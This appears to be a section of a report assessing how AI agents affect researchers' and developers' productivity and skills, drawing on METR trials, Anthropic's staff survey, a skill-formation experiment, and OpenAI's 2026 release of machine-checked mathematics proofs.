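Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight of a developer's tasks and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them choosier.

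Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The formula above avoids this problem by counting only the person's own time, but people switching between several agents may not know that either.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but the February update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase. That caution seems right. Some speedup is still plausible, because a developer who refuses to work without a tool probably finds it useful.

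More recent figures are self-reported. VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimate that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. People may judge value better than time saved, but METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt both kinds of estimate.

METR has proposed several replacements, each with a drawback. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but those tasks may not resemble the work developers would choose to do. Nadgir and colleagues assigned fixed tasks when they timed people rerunning the code of 20 papers with and without an agent. METR could also randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would make recruitment even harder, since half of the volunteers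 would have to give up AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept this.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated a 50% gain in productivity on average. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

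Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed for light oversight. The survey also predates the current models by more than a year, so its percentages are surely out of date, although in August 2026 Anthropic still found no work that Claude did with little or no human involvement.

The interviews are more useful for understanding how people decide what to delegate. Engineers delegated tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained or boring. One praised Claude for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which is nearly the same condition as in the formula. The time needed to brief Claude also mattered. One engineer didn't bother with Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes, and another described a "cold start problem", in which explaining how the team's code works would take longer than writing the new code.

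Some respondents spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up its code and put extra effort into understanding code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they tested more thoroughly or kept going on problems they would once have abandoned. Measuring time alone would count both as the same loss. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, so there is no *T* to save on that part.

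The survey responses were not anonymous, all respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. These biases would tend to inflate the productivity estimate, but they make the low figure for full delegation more credible, because staff had little reason to understate what Claude could do.

Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 coding sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude needed less oversight, but the counts would look the same if people had become less careful. Either way, people had fewer occasions to look at the intermediate work.

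### Whether people can still supervise

Several interviewees worried that their skills were fading. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it too much. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have recognized the problem.

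In the formula, a researcher who loses skill has a lower *g*, the share of failures that the check catches. If *g* falls from 80% to 60%, the average time at a 46% success rate rises from 4.2 hours to 6.0. Because a missed failure looks like a success, the researcher wouldn't notice this when checking, and checking might even seem to get faster.

Engineers also described learning that used to happen by accident. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the fault, and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer skips that reading. One engineer used to recall a tool's settings instantly in conversations with colleagues and now has to ask AI.

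Besides these impressions, there is experimental evidence. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial for Anthropic in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learned Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant while writing code with it. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

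The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when checking an agent's code. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who mostly had it write the code. That comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

The trial measured what people remembered a few minutes after one short session, so it is weak evidence about skills lost over years. It also used a chat assistant, and people would probably learn less with an agent that writes, runs and repairs the code by itself.

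Not all of Anthropic's staff were worried. One engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if they were needed. Another thought that testing ideas more quickly had made learning faster. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes coding will go back to how it was. Some engineers still occasionally solve problems by hand to stay in practice, including ones they know Claude could solve.

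### Graduate students and hand calculation

The concern is greater for people who don't have the skills yet. One senior engineer at Anthropic uses AI mainly when they already know what the right answer looks like, which they learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". Junior staff now ask senior colleagues fewer questions, although one senior colleague thought the junior staff got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

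Graduate students learn much of their trade through routine work. A student who cleans the survey file from the start of this report will find the respondent who reports forty working hours and no income, and will have to work out what that could mean. Years later, when an agent cleans a similar file, that student may think to check how it handled such respondents, while someone who has only seen finished tables would have less reason to check. The cost formula omits this benefit because it counts the three hours of work only as a loss.

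The usual reply is that researchers have given up such work before. They once calculated regressions by hand, and few people think research suffered when software took over. An interviewee at Anthropic made a similar point about linked lists, a basic way of storing data that programmers once had to build themselves and modern languages handle automatically. Another interviewee agreed that programming had changed in this way but thought something had been lost, because most engineers no longer understand how a computer's memory works.

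The comparison with hand calculation holds for tasks that software does reliably. Nobody needs to supervise the arithmetic in a regression package, so researchers who can't do that arithmetic lose little, though they still need to know what the regression assumes. The comparison is weaker for an agent that fails at half of its tasks, because somebody has to find the failures. As agents become more reliable, or as automatic checks replace human ones, more skills will become as dispensable as long division. Until then, a department could ask students to do their first project largely by hand and let them delegate the routine parts of later ones. The first project would take longer, but it would teach students how to check the delegated work.

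### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

Automatic checking has gone furthest in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the collection covers 372 problems in fields such as geometry, algebra and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

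Many of the proofs came with a formal version, written in the programming language Lean, that breaks each argument into steps so basic that a computer can check them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, puts the number at 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals, or about 42%.

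OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two were withdrawn because they used a construction from that paper. By October 8, OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error that mattered, so the withdrawn papers presumably had no complete formal version. The repository had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

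Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but hardly anyone had yet read the others. Human mathematicians also publish mistakes. The company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages.

Formal checking replaces the slowest part of a referee's work, which is confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. After corrections, the proof ran to more than 500 pages, and it was not formally verified until November 2026. The time needed for formalization is now falling quickly. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.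 Formal checking makes a low success rate acceptable, because a failed proof wastes computing time but takes almost none of a mathematician's time.

People still have to check what the proof proves. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier OpenAI release, explains that Lean guarantees only the statement written in Lean. A person has to read that statement to check that it correctly translates the conjecture named in the title. If someone formalized Helfgott's theorem with a definition of "prime" that included 1, Lean could accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. In May 2026, Meta published what it presented as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which turned out to be full of errors.

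Someone also has to check the proofs for shortcuts. The Lean command "sorry" accepts a step without proof, so a single use can undermine every result that depends on it. It is easy to search for, and noze found none in the ten main files of OpenAI's August release. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results, each of which had a Lean certificate. In October, OpenAI released many more papers than it had formalized and left much of the checking to mathematicians.

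Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. One of the October results with a Lean certificate proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, tried to read the paper the night it was released. In messages published on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz calls it "impossible to read" without AI help and describes many of its citations as irrelevant and confusing. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. OpenAI has promised clearer papers in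 future releases and will fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the major results.
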